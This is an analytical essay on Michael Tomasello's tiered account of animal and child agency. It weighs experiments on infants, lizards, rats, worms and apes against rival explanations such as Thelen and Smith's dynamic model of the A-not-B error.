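Michael Tomasello, who has long compared how young children and apes handle the same problems, asked in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) how much of an animal's behaviour the animal itself controls. In the German edition, *Die Evolution des Handelns*, Tomasello (2024) separates control from complexity. A spider's web is as complicated as anything a monkey makes, but he thinks inherited biology controls most of the weaving. He allows that spiders, ants and bees make a few decisions of their own. His question about how much the spider decides differs from Frankfurt's, which was whether it guides its legs.

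Tomasello told the physicist Sean Carroll in an interview that animals evolved to gather information and decide for themselves in unpredictable situations, where no inherited reaction would be reliable. Natural selection explains why all squirrels hide nuts, for example, but it can't have determined where a particular squirrel should put a particular nut in a garden that none of its ancestors saw. Tomasello also compared a traffic light that changes on a timer, whatever the traffic, with an imagined one that has a camera and turns green for the longest queue.

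Tomasello (2024), in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, describes agency as a stack of control systems. On the action tier, an animal pursues a goal by comparing what it perceives with what it wants. An executive tier supervises the action tier, so that the animal can imagine possible actions and their likely results. A metacognitive tier supervises the executive tier, so that the animal can reconsider how it is deciding. Humans also form shared agencies, in which they pursue a goal together and regulate one another's contributions.

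| What the animal gains | 2022 name | 2024 name | Living model | Age in children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action tier: pursuing a goal | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Lizards | From birth |
| Executive tier: choosing between imagined options | Intentional | Intentional | Squirrels | 9–12 months |
| Metacognitive tier: reviewing its own decisions | Rational | Metacognitive | Chimpanzees | 3–4 years |
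| Shared agency: pursuing goals as a "we" | Socially normative | Joint, then collective | Humans | Joint at 9–12 months, collective at 3–4 years |

Tomasello changed the names when he applied the scheme to children, using "metacognitive" in place of "rational" because it describes the mechanism and avoids the other meanings of "rational", such as choosing consistently. Tomasello (2024), in *Agency and Cognitive Development*, argues that young infants can represent and learn about only what is actually the case, that toddlers can also learn about what is possible, and that preschool children can also learn about what must or ought to be so. He thinks learning alone can't explain this order, because if it could, children would be able to learn anything at any age.

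Nobody can run experiments on the first mammals, so Tomasello uses living species as models for extinct ones, a method borrowed from comparative biology (Spinuzzi, 2023, *Reading :: The Evolution of Agency*). However, the lines leading to lizards and squirrels separated more than 300 million years ago, and lizards have kept evolving since. If squirrels have a capacity that lizards lack, early mammals may have acquired it, or the ancestors of lizards may have lost it.

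*Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking*, a commentary on an earlier book of Tomasello's, raises a similar doubt about using modern chimpanzees as a model for the last ancestor they share with humans. Kozintsev (2024), in *Вверх по ступеням агентности*, a Russian review of the 2022 book, defends the choice, arguing that chimpanzees have changed far less than humans since the two lineages split. But he points out that very long periods separate the species Tomasello uses as models, and that we know little about the minds of the fish, amphibians and early primates that would fill the gaps. The apparent jumps from one kind of agency to the next may come partly from choosing species so far apart.

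Birds make the inference even harder. *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, emptywheel's blog post on the book, includes a passage in which Tomasello sets birds aside. He thinks crows and parrots almost certainly evolved executive skills separately from mammals. But birds are more closely related to lizards than squirrels are. Either an executive tier evolved twice, as he supposes, or the common ancestor of all these animals already had some of it, and lizards may have inherited it too.

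### Go or no go, either or

In Tomasello's sense, a goal-directed agent decides only whether to perform a given action now. This is a go/no-go decision. An intentional agent imagines at least two actions with their likely results and picks one before acting, which is an either/or decision. If V(a) is what an action a is worth to the animal at the moment and θ is the least value that will set it moving, we can write the two rules like this:

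Go/no-go: do a if V(a) > θ

Either/or: estimate V(a) and V(b), then do whichever has the higher value

Suppose a small beetle nearby is worth 5, a large one behind a stone is worth 8, and θ is 4. Catching one beetle will frighten off the other. A go/no-go animal that notices the small beetle first will eat it, because 5 is more than 4. An either/or animal that has noticed both will leave the small beetle alone.

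The rules are harder to tell apart when an animal sees two things at once and takes the better one. It may have compared them, or each may have exerted its own pull until one pull set off a movement. Imagine an animal that accepts food A, when it is alone, after either 1 or 3 seconds, with equal chances. It accepts food B, when it is alone, after either 2 or 4 seconds. Now we offer both and let the two go/no-go processes race. There are four equally likely combinations:

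- A is ready at 1 second and B at 2, so the animal takes A at 1 second.
- A is ready at 1 second and B at 4, so it takes A at 1 second.
- A is ready at 3 seconds and B at 2, so it takes B at 2 seconds.
- A is ready at 3 seconds and B at 4, so it takes A at 3 seconds.

The animal chooses A three times out of four and appears to prefer it on reflection, even though it hasn't compared the options. It chooses in 1.75 seconds on average, less than the 2 seconds it takes to accept A alone. Shapiro, Siller and Kacelnik (2008) tested this idea on starlings. They timed how quickly each bird accepted an option presented alone and used those times to predict which option it would choose when it saw two. The times predicted the birds' choices well, and the birds took no longer to choose between two options than to accept one.

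So a preference is poor evidence of an either/or decision. Tomasello's own tests mostly avoid this problem by using situations where the most attractive option is the wrong one. To succeed, the animal or child has to hold back from that option before acting.

### Infants who go for what attracts them

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom's *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007) seems to be the most direct evidence against the view that infants make only go/no-go decisions. Six- and ten-month-old infants watched a wooden figure with large eyes try to climb a hill. A second figure pushed it up from below, and a third pushed it back down. An experimenter then held out the helper and the hinderer. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

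Tomasello reinterprets this as a go/no-go decision. The infants may have come to like the helper while they watched, then gone for it when they saw it again, without comparing it with the other figure. This reading needs a small addition to explain another result in the same experiment. When infants had to choose between the hinderer and a figure that had neither helped nor hindered, seven out of eight at each age took the neutral one. There was no helper to attract them, but they may have been unwilling to touch the hinderer. A "no go" for the hinderer and a "go" for the neutral figure would produce the same result.

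It is now uncertain whether young infants prefer helpers. Lucca and colleagues (2025) repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories with 567 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old. About 49 per cent chose the helper, as we would expect if they chose at random. If young infants don't reliably prefer helpers, Tomasello has one less objection to answer, but the experiment doesn't support his view.

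Tomasello relies more on the A-not-B error, in which babies search under the cloth where they found a toy before, even though it is now hidden under another. At eight months, an infant will readily lift a single cloth to get a toy. Tomasello says this takes only a go/no-go decision, whether to lift it or not. With two cloths, each attractive for a good reason, the infant seems to face an either/or decision and often gets it wrong. Infants don't search reliably in the new place until around 11 months.

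In another test, an experimenter puts a toy behind clear glass, and the infant can get it only by reaching round the side. Infants up to 11 months tend to reach straight for the toy and bang into the glass, even after doing so several times. Tomasello concludes that they see a chance to grasp something and act on it, without choosing between a direct reach and a roundabout one.

Tomasello mentions another possible explanation, that the infants consider both actions but can't suppress the more tempting one. He answers that the two explanations go together, because anyone who picks an option before acting must hold back the others. This is true of successful choices, but we can't tell from a failure to hold back whether the infant had imagined an alternative. The American psychologist Adele Diamond, who carried out much of the barrier research, found that infants could reach round an opaque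 box at a younger age than round a transparent one. So they could already reach round a barrier, but the sight of the toy kept them from doing it.

### A rival account of the A-not-B error

The American psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith explained the error without assuming that the infant decides between places. On their dynamic account, a reach results from pulls that change from moment to moment. Seeing the toy vanish at B creates a pull towards B, which fades while the infant waits. Each earlier reach to A leaves a memory trace that makes another reach to A a little more likely.

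In a much simplified version with invented numbers, each reach to A adds 0.1 to the pull of A, so four reaches make it 0.4. The pull of B starts at 1 and keeps 70 per cent of its strength each second. After two seconds it is 0.49, so the infant reaches correctly. After three it is 0.34, so she goes back to A. If an older infant's pull towards B keeps 90 per cent of its strength each second, it is still 0.43 after eight seconds, and she makes the error only if she has to wait for nine. The model that Thelen, Smith and two colleagues published in 2001 has a continuous range of possible reaches and includes random variation, but it produces errors for the same reasons.

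Two results reported by Smith, Thelen and colleagues (1999) fit this account well. In one experiment, there was no toy under either lid. The experimenter waved a lid and put it back, several times at A and then at B, and infants still returned to A. In another, infants sat on a parent's lap for the reaches to A, and the error largely disappeared when the parent stood them up before the experimenter moved to B. According to the dynamic account, the memory of reaching is partly a memory of how the body moved, so it has less influence once the infant's posture has changed.

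Tomasello could accept these findings as descriptions of young infants. A creature that makes only go/no-go decisions follows the strongest pull, and standing up may weaken the pull of A. But the findings are a problem for his account of older infants, because a baby can make the error sitting down and avoid it standing up without having developed an executive tier in between. So when an 11-month-old stops making the error, we can't infer that she has developed one, because her memory of the toy at B may just last longer.

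Infants also seem to improve gradually. Diamond (1985), whom Tomasello cites for the age of success, tested infants repeatedly over several months and lengthened the wait between hiding and searching. At seven and a half months, a wait of under two seconds was enough to cause errors, and the wait needed grew by about two seconds a month, to more than ten seconds at twelve months. Some older children make a similar mistake when the task is harder. Spencer, Smith and Thelen (2001) buried toys in a long, unmarked sandbox, and two-year-olds who had found toys at A dug too close to A when the toy was at B.

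A gradual change can still have a fairly abrupt effect. In the 2001 model, once the connections that support a memory become strong enough, the memory can sustain itself after the cue has gone. A psychologist would have reason to call this a new stage, but it would be a stage in how long a memory lasts, not the arrival of a tier that simulates actions. The A-not-B error does little to distinguish Tomasello's account from Thelen and Smith's. His best support for a broader shift comes from other skills that appear at about the same age, such as pointing things out to adults.

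### Toddlers who choose before acting

Better evidence comes from older children. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) hid a toy in one of two places and asked 20-month-olds to point to it after a delay. On some trials the children hadn't seen where the toy went. One group had learned that they could look to a parent for help, while the other had to decide alone. The children who could ask for help did so mainly when the choice was difficult, and they made fewer mistakes than the other group. Tomasello compares this with experiments in which rats, dolphins and monkeys turn down a hard test with a large reward and take a smaller reward that is easier to get. He concludes that the toddlers, like the animals, weigh the options before choosing.

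A sceptic can explain the result without assuming that the child compares her options. She might point whenever one place attracts her strongly enough and turn to her parent whenever neither does. When she turns to her parent, she has made two "no go" decisions followed by a "go". This would be sensible, and it might even require her to sense that she is unsure, but she would not need to imagine pointing and asking side by side.

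Tomasello also cites Kim, Sodian and Proust (2020), who found that children of 12 and 24 months took longer to decide when they were less certain. This is consistent with the children comparing options, and few other data come from near the age at which he thinks the executive tier appears. But uncertainty may also slow a race between options, since weak pulls take longer to set off a movement. A more informative test would compare how long a child takes to accept each option alone with how long she takes when both are present, as in the starling experiment.

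Tomasello thinks perhaps the strongest evidence comes from Herrmann, Misch and Tomasello's *Uniquely human self-control begins at school age* (2015). Each 36-month-old first saw a small reward nearby and then a large one farther off. Experimenters had shown the children that going for one meant losing the other, so they couldn't take the near reward and then look for others. In a related task, a method that had worked before was no longer the right one, and the children had to switch before acting. They did about as well as chimpanzees but not as well as six-year-olds.

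This rules out a strategy of trying one option after another. It also comes closer than the other experiments to ruling out a race, since the near reward should tempt children more. An experimenter could test this further by offering each reward by itself. If children set off faster for the small near one but choose the large far one when offered both, neither first impressions nor the strength of a pull would explain their choice.

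Even so, the children were three years old, an age at which, according to Tomasello, the metacognitive tier is already beginning to emerge. His clearest evidence of either/or choice therefore comes from children more than two years older than the age at which he thinks it begins. The results at 20 months are closer to that age, but his evidence for the first months after the supposed shift is mainly the A-not-B error and the glass barrier, which have other good explanations.

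### Lizards and squirrels

The lizards in Tomasello's account hunt darting insects and must avoid predators. As emptywheel summarises the book, a lizard leaves its hiding place, finds a spot with insects, picks one and chases it. If the situation changes, it freezes and then responds to the change. Tomasello describes this behaviour as a chain of go/no-go decisions. The lizard can stop everything it is doing, but it can't hold back one imagined action in favour of another.

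Experiments outside the book support his view that lizards act flexibly on goals. Leal and Powell (2012) tested six Puerto Rican anoles, small tree-dwelling lizards that normally strike at moving prey. To get food from a well, the anoles had to remove a plastic disc covering it. Four succeeded, some by biting the disc's edge and some by levering it up with their snouts. These four then learned which of two discs hid the food. When the experimenters put the food under the other disc, two of the four learned to reverse their choice.

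The reversal resembles a task in the 2015 experiment that required three-year-olds to give up a method that had worked. The children switched methods before acting, but the lizards may have needed repeated failures to weaken the old habit, so the reversal doesn't show that lizards consider alternatives in advance.

Szabo, Hoefer and Whiting (2020) ran an experiment more like the glass-barrier one. They put food inside a see-through mesh cylinder and tested whether five species of Australian skink would enter at an open end instead of pushing straight at the food. The lizards were able to hold back from the direct approach, and blue-tongued skinks touched the wall least often. The experimenters concluded that this kind of inhibition is probably widespread among lizards. The comparison with infants is imperfect because mesh is easier to see than clean glass. But if reaching round a barrier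 is evidence that an 11-month-old has an executive tier, the skinks' success seems to be at least some evidence that they have one too.

Lizards also weigh benefits against drawbacks. Balaskó and Cabanac (1998) kept young iguanas in a tank with ordinary food under a warm lamp and lettuce, which iguanas like, at the cold end. The iguanas went out for lettuce even though they had enough to eat, but they went less often as the air got colder. A single go/no-go rule could explain this, if an iguana sets off only when its liking for lettuce exceeds the unpleasantness of the cold.

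Tomasello's wording leaves it unclear where he would put such trade-offs. In the 2024 article, "value-based choice", in which the value of one option rises or falls relative to another, requires an executive tier. But Tomasello (2025), in *Attention in evolutionary perspective*, describes goal-directed organisms as making value-based decisions. If "goal-directed" means the same there as in the typology, lizards can make them too, but he may be using the word loosely for all agents.

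Tomasello describes a squirrel on a branch that spots a nut on a lower branch. It can jump, or it can go back to the trunk and run down. The squirrel looks at the nut, then at the trunk, then at the nut again. Tomasello infers that it is imagining the two routes. The glances suggest this, but the squirrel might only be gathering information. If it looks at the gap, finds it too wide, looks at the trunk and sets off, it has made one "no go" decision and one "go" decision. It is also easy, as the emptywheel post observes, to attribute human planning to an animal that hesitates as we do.

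Recordings from rats provide firmer evidence for mammals. Rats also pause at forks in a maze and look one way and then the other. The American psychologist Edward Tolman studied this behaviour in the 1930s and called it vicarious trial and error. Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from the hippocampus, where particular cells fire when a rat is at particular places. When a rat stopped at a fork, cells for places ahead of it fired in sequence, first along one arm and then along the other. Van der Meer and Redish (2009) found that cells that respond to reward also became active at the decision point.

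These recordings show that the rat's brain represents places the rat has not yet gone to, including places along a path it then doesn't take, as Tomasello's account of an executive tier requires. They don't prove that the rat compares the two arms and acts on the comparison. Equivalent recordings from lizards would clarify the difference between Tomasello's first two kinds of agency much more than further observations of hunting or hoarding would.

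### The worm below the limit

Tomasello draws the lower boundary of agency above *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 nerve cells. emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution* gives his reasons. The worm lives among bacteria and eats them, and it moves if it finds none or meets something noxious. He finds it hard to imagine that a creature with so few nerve cells has a goal, so he calls it an "animate actor" rather than an agent. In the interview with Carroll, he also doubted that single-celled organisms have goals, but said he was just speculating.

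Yet Tomasello's standard example of a control system is the thermostat, which he says has a goal even though it has no nerve cells. If a thermostat can have a goal, we can't exclude the worm just because its nervous system is small.

In fact, *C. elegans* regulates its temperature in much the same way. Hedgecock and Russell (1975) raised worms with food at one temperature and then put them on a plate that was cool at one end and warm at the other. The worms moved towards the temperature they had been raised at and crawled along the band of the plate where they found it. Worms that had gone hungry at a certain temperature tended to leave it. The worm therefore revises its own reference value r in the feedback equation, whereas a person has to change a thermostat's.

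Tomasello can reply that he uses the thermostat only to model the structure of agency, and that a real agent needs something more. In a passage that the emptywheel post quotes, he says that scientists infer agency when an organism acts flexibly towards its goal in new situations, but not when each stimulus triggers a fixed response. By this standard a thermostat is not an agent, which removes the apparent contradiction.

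The worm does better by this standard than Tomasello suggests. Matty and colleagues (2022) placed copper, which repels worms, between the animals and an attractive smell. Hungry worms crossed the copper more often than well-fed ones, so the same stimuli led to different behaviour depending on the animal's condition. This flexibility is modest, and much less than an anole shows when it levers the lid off a food well. But "purely stimulus driven" is too strong, and there seem to be many degrees of flexibility between the worm and the lizard, with no obvious point at which agency begins.

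Under Burge's account of primitive agency and the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, even single cells count as agents, but these criteria concern only whether a movement is the organism's own doing. By agency, Tomasello means a psychological capacity, the individual's control over what it decides. He can therefore agree that the worm's crawling is something the worm does and still deny that the worm is a psychological agent. He can't derive that denial from the feedback model, so he has to say how much flexibility psychological agency requires.

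### Two other meanings of "goal-directed" and "intentional"

Psychologists who study animal learning set a stricter standard for calling behaviour "goal-directed" than Tomasello does. Their usual test comes from Adams and Dickinson (1981), who trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made one kind repellent by giving the rats a nausea-inducing injection after they ate it. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever, which now delivered no pellets.

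Rats pressed the lever less if they had come to dislike the pellets they had worked for than if they had come to dislike the free ones. The lever produced no food in the final test, so the rats couldn't have learned there that pressing led to something nasty. They must have known which food the lever used to produce and taken their new dislike of it into account. For these researchers, an action is goal-directed only if it passes this test of outcome devaluation. Otherwise it is a habit, which a familiar situation triggers regardless of how much the animal now values the result.

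The same rat can do both. Adams (1982) found that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. More practice had made the same action independent of its outcome. In this sense, "goal-directed" describes particular actions, not kinds of animal. Tomasello also allows that an animal's freedom to decide may differ between areas of behaviour, but he labels each species by the highest kind of control it has.

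Outcome devaluation also classifies behaviour differently from Tomasello's distinction between go/no-go and either/or decisions. A rat with one lever makes a go/no-go decision, to press or not, yet it decides in light of an absent outcome. A rat with two levers might habitually choose the one that has yielded better rewards and keep choosing it after the food has become repellent. Tomasello's intentional agent both considers several options and imagines what each will lead to. Most of the infant experiments he cites vary the number or attractiveness of the options, rather than changing the value of an outcome and testing whether behaviour changes.

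Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008) did this with children between one and four years old. The children touched pictures on a screen to play different cartoon clips, then watched one clip until they were bored with it. In a final test without clips, children over about two touched the picture for the boring clip less often, but younger children didn't. By the standard of animal-learning research, goal-directed action on this task appeared at around two, whereas Tomasello ascribes goal-directed agency to newborns and intentional agency to children of nine to twelve months. The delay may partly reflect the demands of the task. If it doesn't, the younger toddlers, whom Tomasello counts as intentional agents, were choosing without using the outcome's current value, which is difficult to reconcile with imagining outcomes.

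In the philosophy of action, "intentional" often has a stronger sense, that of acting for a reason the agent could give in answer to Anscombe's question "Why?", which no squirrel can do. The American philosopher Michael Bratman's account in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is a closer comparison because it concerns the role of an intention after a choice has been made.

Bratman argued that intentions are commitments, and that we form them as parts of larger, unfinished plans. Suppose on Monday a woman decides to take the nine o'clock train to the coast on Saturday. She now has to work out how to get a ticket, and she turns down an invitation to breakfast in town that morning. On Thursday she doesn't reconsider the trip unless something relevant has changed. A desire has none of these effects. She can want to be at the coast and at the breakfast without inconsistency, but she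 can't sensibly intend both. Bratman thought that people need such commitments because they have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions.

If Tomasello is right, the squirrel on the branch has part of this. It settles on a route before moving, and its choice controls what it does next. It may also change course if a branch breaks. But it carries out its choice in seconds, and nothing in the example suggests that choosing the trunk leaves it with a further problem to solve or rules out something it would otherwise do that afternoon. The three-year-old who passes up the near reward has to keep to her decision only until she reaches the far one.

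Experimenters can test without language whether an agent sticks to a decision. Cheng and colleagues (2023) had adults steer a figure across a grid towards either of two equally good destinations. Sometimes an unexpected drift pushed the figure off course and made the other destination the better choice. People often kept going towards their original destination, while a program that recalculated the best move at every step switched. An experimenter could similarly offer a squirrel two equal nuts and slightly lengthen its chosen route after it set off. If the squirrel carried on, it might be committed or only slow to change direction, so the experimenter would also have to find out whether it had stopped considering the other nut.

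## Rational control: checking one's own decision

In his 2022 book, Tomasello called agents "rational" if they can treat their own decisions as possibly mistaken. A woman who has decided to take a train needs this capacity to reconsider the trip, as she should if she hears that the drivers may strike, though she would waste time if she reconsidered it every hour. Tomasello believes that great apes and children over about three have this capacity, and that squirrels and toddlers don't. Other writers use "rational" for two quite different things.

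### Three meanings of "rational"

Economists tend to call an agent rational if it chooses consistently. Suppose someone would pay a penny to swap a plum for a pear, another to swap the pear for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a plum. After three swaps she has a plum again and has lost three pence, so her preferences are inconsistent. Great apes do reasonably well by the standard of consistency. In *Great Apes' Risk-Taking Strategies in a Decision Making Task*, Haun, Nawroth and Call (2011) let chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans choose between a safe option and a risky one. All four species took the safe option more often as the chance of success fell, as they would if they were comparing expected values (the size of a reward multiplied by the chance of getting it). But an agent can choose consistently without thinking about its choices, and consistent choices can be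 foolish, like going out without a coat in all weathers.

Many philosophers would call a man irrational if freezing weather made no difference to whether he wore a coat, because he would not be responding to a reason to wear one. In this sense, a woman who puts on a coat because she feels cold acts rationally, even if she gives it no thought.

Reflecting on one's reasons is a more demanding capacity. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, a review of 25 years of research, describes it as examining one's own knowledge critically and adjusting it to new evidence. The woman would be doing this if she wondered whether feeling cold was a good guide to the weather or only a sign that she had been sitting still too long. Reflection doesn't guarantee a good answer. A gambler may think hard about whether last night's dream gives him a reason to back a particular horse,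 and wrongly conclude that it does.

### What the metacognitive tier does

In Tomasello's model, the executive tier imagines possible actions and picks one, and the metacognitive tier monitors and revises the executive tier's work. Suppose the walker at the fork chose the river path because she believed it was dry. A few minutes later she meets a man whose trousers are wet to the knee. If she has a metacognitive tier, she can recall her decision and the belief behind it, compare them with what she has just seen, and keep or change the decision. She may also put off deciding until she has looked over the next rise.

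An animal can change course without checking its earlier decision. A dog chasing a ball turns when the ball bounces, but it only needs to respond to where the ball is now, not assess whether its earlier path was a mistake. An animal with an executive tier but no metacognitive tier could also take in new facts and make a new choice. In both cases the new information replaces the old, whereas the walker weighs one against the other.

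Choosing afresh and revising an earlier choice often lead to the same action, so an experimenter needs a situation where they lead to different actions, such as when new evidence contradicts old evidence of equal quality. An animal that follows only the latest evidence will switch, while one that considers both has a reason to look again before acting.

### Misleading windows and disagreeing partners

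In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming, Tomasello and colleagues (2022) built an apparatus to create this situation. Each participant looked through side windows into two boxes. Both held a reward, but one reward looked bigger, and the participant chose a box. Before handing anything over, the experimenter rotated the boxes by 90 degrees, so that a second pair of windows faced the participant. The rewards looked the same as before on some trials, while on others magnifying and minimising lenses reversed their apparent sizes. The participant could then choose again at once or first peek into the boxes from above.

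In another experiment, the conflict came from a partner. The participant watched the experimenter put a reward in one of two boxes. The experimenter then secretly let the partner, sitting opposite, see a reward in the other box, so the partner picked that one. The boxes then moved across to the participant, who could peek inside before choosing. In control trials, the partner picked the box the participant expected.

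| Group | Conflicting windows | Disagreeing partner |
|---|---|---|
| Great apes | 18 tested; peeked more after conflict | 17 tested; no clear difference |
| Three-year-olds | 64 tested; no clear difference | 72 tested; peeked more after conflict |
| Five-year-olds | 66 tested; peeked more after conflict | 42 tested; peeked more after conflict |

The statistical support for this pattern is weaker than it might appear from the table. Within each experiment, the groups did not differ reliably in how much conflict affected them (p = 0.33 for the windows and 0.31 for the partner; the usual threshold is 0.05). The contrast emerged when O'Madagain and colleagues pooled the experiments and tested whether each group was more sensitive to one kind of conflict than to the other (p = 0.003). Apes responded more to conflicting windows than to a disagreeing partner, three-year-olds did the opposite, and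 five-year-olds responded to both. This is fairly good evidence that apes and young children differ in what makes them look again, but weaker evidence that apes ignore disagreement altogether, because a small effect is easy to miss in a sample of 17.

The apes may also have had less reason to take their partners seriously. In a follow-up test, participants didn't know where the reward was but could see that their partner did. Five-year-olds followed the partner's choice 91 per cent of the time and three-year-olds 88 per cent. The apes did so 63 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The test was meant to rule out the possibility that the apes weren't paying attention, and it does. But if apes give a partner's choice so little weight when they know nothing themselves, they are unlikely to doubt what they have seen when the partner disagrees.

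More recent work also suggests that chimpanzees take some notice of others. The conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) describes an experiment in which 22 chimpanzees made a choice and then watched a competitor choose the opposite. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they had it (p = 0.043). However, the two conditions differ in both the chimpanzee's evidence and the competitor's, and a chimpanzee that has chosen without evidence may be ready to switch whatever the competitor knows.

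### Had the children already decided?

Tomasello says that participants in the partner experiment first chose and then saw someone choose differently. This order matters to his argument because he holds that the metacognitive tier assesses decisions already made. But a later article, *Three- and 5-year-old children know their current belief might be wrong* (Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2024), points out that the children had not explicitly chosen a box before they saw their partner's choice. They may not have made up their minds yet, in which case they were only gathering information for a first decision.

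The 2024 experiment removes this doubt. Children looked into two boxes, one containing, say, a toy dog and the other a toy fox, and pointed to the one with the dog. A puppet then looked inside and either agreed or said that the dog was in the other box. The children could look again before giving a final answer. Both the 36 three-year-olds and the 41 five-year-olds looked again more often when the puppet disagreed.

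The difference was modest. Among the three-year-olds, 13 rechecked more after disagreement, 5 rechecked more after agreement, and 14 rechecked equally often in both cases. Among the five-year-olds, the numbers were 10, 5 and 24. The difference may have been modest partly because the experimenters had encouraged the children to take an extra look whenever they liked, and many did so even when the puppet agreed with them.

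Helming and colleagues also found that after a disagreement, children were more likely to look first into the box they hadn't chosen, which was the one the puppet had pointed to. The researchers take this as evidence that the children were re-evaluating the basis for their decision. But a child who just looked wherever the puppet pointed would show the same pattern, since an agreeing puppet pointed to the child's own box. The higher rate of rechecking after disagreement is therefore better evidence of re-evaluation than which box the children looked into first.

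### When it pays to look again

Looking again takes time and effort, so a sensible agent won't always do it. Suppose an ape has picked the left-hand box. It will get a reward worth 10 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. A second look costs 1 and reveals for certain where the reward is. If the ape looks, it ends up with 10 − 1 = 9. If it doesn't, it can expect 10 times its chance of being right:

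- At a confidence of 0.5, it can expect 5 without looking, so it should look.
- At a confidence of 0.95, it can expect 9.5 without looking, so it should go ahead.

The two policies are equally good at a confidence of 0.9. More generally, if R is the reward, c the cost of looking and p the ape's confidence, it should look when

(1 − p)R > c

The left-hand side is the loss the ape can expect from being wrong. Raising the reward to 30 makes a second look worthwhile even at a confidence of 0.95, because the expected loss is then 1.5. Real apes behave roughly this way. Tomasello reports Marsh and MacDonald's finding that orangutans searched for information most often when searching took little energy, the chance of error was high and the reward was large.

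The rule doesn't specify how the ape keeps track of p. The ape might think something like "I believe the reward is on the left, but that belief could be false". Or the conflicting evidence might make it uneasy and hesitant, and it might look again whenever the unease is strong enough. In the second case, the ape would be monitoring a feeling without representing its belief as a belief. Its behaviour would be exactly the same as in the first case if the unease grew steadily as confidence fell, and the ape looked again whenever the unease passed the level that corresponds to a confidence of 0.9.

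### Feelings of uncertainty

The same dispute arose earlier over opt-out tests, in which an animal can decline a difficult problem and take a smaller reward instead. Monkeys and a few other species learn to do this, often after hundreds of trials. Suda-King devised a version that requires little or no training. Someone hid a large reward in one of two blue cups and put a small reward in a yellow cup in full view. Orangutans chose the correct blue cup if they had watched the large reward being hidden, and often settled for the yellow cup if they had not.

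In information-seeking tests, an animal can improve its chances instead of declining. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of two tubes. Apes that hadn't seen which tube it was in bent down to look through them before choosing. A simple habit of taking food they had located and looking around for food they hadn't could explain this. Call later found that apes didn't look if they had heard the food rattle inside a tube, or if they had seen that the other tube was empty. So they looked only when they lacked information, however they might have got it.

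People who describe such animals as "knowing that they don't know" credit them with metacognition, or thinking about thinking. In *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling*, Proust and Goupil favour a more modest description. As Tomasello presents their view, a toddler in such a test monitors a feeling of uncertainty rather than a thought. Proust and Goupil call this procedural metacognition. For example, when a name is on the tip of your tongue, the feeling that you know it keeps you searching, and you can act on that feeling without a theory of memory or even the concept of memory.

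Tomasello accepts their description of toddlers and says that, in his terms, the executive tier does this monitoring. A toddler who asks a parent for help has sensed that pointing to a box may not succeed. But he thinks the apes in the window experiment did something different, because they had already made a decision and acted on their belief about which reward was bigger before they questioned that belief.

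Timing alone isn't enough to draw this distinction. Goupil and Kouider, in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, found that infants persisted more after a correct choice than after an incorrect one. After errors, the infants' brain activity also showed a pattern that researchers associate with monitoring one's own performance. These infants were evaluating decisions they had already made, at an age when Tomasello thinks they have no metacognitive tier. He could reasonably answer that they had no new evidence to compare with the old, but then the distinction would depend on what the agent compares rather than on when it checks.

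O'Madagain and colleagues argue that the apes and children did compare their old belief with the new evidence. After a conflict, participants were more likely to peek first into the box that the new evidence counted against. If they had been thinking only of the new evidence, the original evidence should have made no difference. This result is stronger than the corresponding one with the puppet, because here the participants' first look went against the latest cue. But an earlier choice can influence a later movement in simpler ways, as when babies reach for the wrong cloth in the A-not-B task. The first look shows that the original evidence still had some effect on the participants, but it doesn't establish whether they thought of themselves as having a belief.

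They also argue that if unease merely triggered a search, animals would search at random, whereas the participants looked in the right place, inside the boxes. However, participants in the window experiment had practised peeking into the boxes in warm-up trials, and the experimenters excluded those who didn't peek. An animal that had learned where to look could look there as soon as it felt uncertain.

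### Evidence about evidence

Experiments on chimpanzees have since made the feeling-based explanation harder to defend, at least in its simplest form. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees evidence that food was in one place and then evidence that it was in another. The animals changed their first choice if the new evidence was stronger, but not if it was weaker. The researchers conclude that chimpanzees evaluate conflicting evidence metacognitively.

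Sensitivity to the strength of evidence doesn't by itself require that. If strong evidence adds 3 to the pull of a box and weak evidence adds 1, an animal that follows the stronger pull will behave the same way, whichever evidence comes first.

A more telling experiment used evidence that undermines other evidence. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes a version in which 22 chimpanzees chose a location either because they had seen food through blurry glass or because they had heard something rattle. The experimenter then showed them a picture of an apple, which could have been what they saw, or a stone, which could have made the noise. In control trials, the experimenter showed them a clear screen or a leaf, which would not explain away the original evidence. The chimpanzees switched to the other location more often after seeing the picture or the stone than in control trials,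 even though neither object was direct evidence of food at the other location.

It is tempting to say that they remembered why they had believed something and saw that it was no longer a good reason. They may have. But an agent could also get the right answer by reasoning only about boxes, food and stones. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in box A or box B, food always rattles when someone shakes its box, and there is a one in ten chance that A contains a stone, wherever the food is. Now A rattles. The rattle was certain if the food is in A, and had a chance of 0.1 if the food is in B, so the probability that the food is in A rises to

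1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91

Then the agent sees a stone in A. The stone would have made the noise in either case, so the rattle no longer favours A, and the probability falls back to 0.5. The calculation doesn't include the agent's own beliefs. The chimpanzees seem to keep track of what caused the sights and sounds they relied on, which is much more than a vague unease, but it remains an open question whether they also think about their beliefs.

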